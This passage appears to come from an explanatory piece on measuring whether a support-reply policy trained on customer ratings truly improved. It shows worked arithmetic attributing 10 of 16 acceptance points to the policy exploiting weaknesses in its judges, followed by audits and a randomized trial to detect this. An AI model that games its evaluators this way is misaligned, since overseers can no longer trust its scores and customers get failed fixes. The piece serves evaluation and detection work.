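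The panel's acceptance rates show how much exploitation accompanied this gain. Suppose the panel accepts 90% of working replies throughout, but the share of failed replies it accepts rises from 30% to 55% under the customer-ratings reward. As the share of replies that work rises from 50% to 60%, the panel's overall acceptance rate goes from 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 76%. If it had still accepted only 30% of failed replies, the total would have been 66%. So 6 of the 16 points come from better replies, and the other 10 come from failed replies that have become more convincing because the policy has learned to exploit weaknesses in its judges.

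Support engineers then read 300 replies from before training and 300 from after, in random order. They look for faults the script can't detect, such as instructions that fix the problem but delete the customer's files. If none of the 300 replies from the trained policy has a given fault, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its replies do. They also read the failed replies that the reward scored highest, because those are the most likely to reveal a blind spot.

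If the 4-point advantage holds in the repeated runs, the company can say that its customers' ratings taught the policy something about fixing faults. It still doesn't know whether customers can follow the instructions as reliably as the script does. To find out, it randomly assigns new customers to the policy trained on ratings or the one trained with the untrained judge, and counts how many in each group report the same fault again within 30 days.
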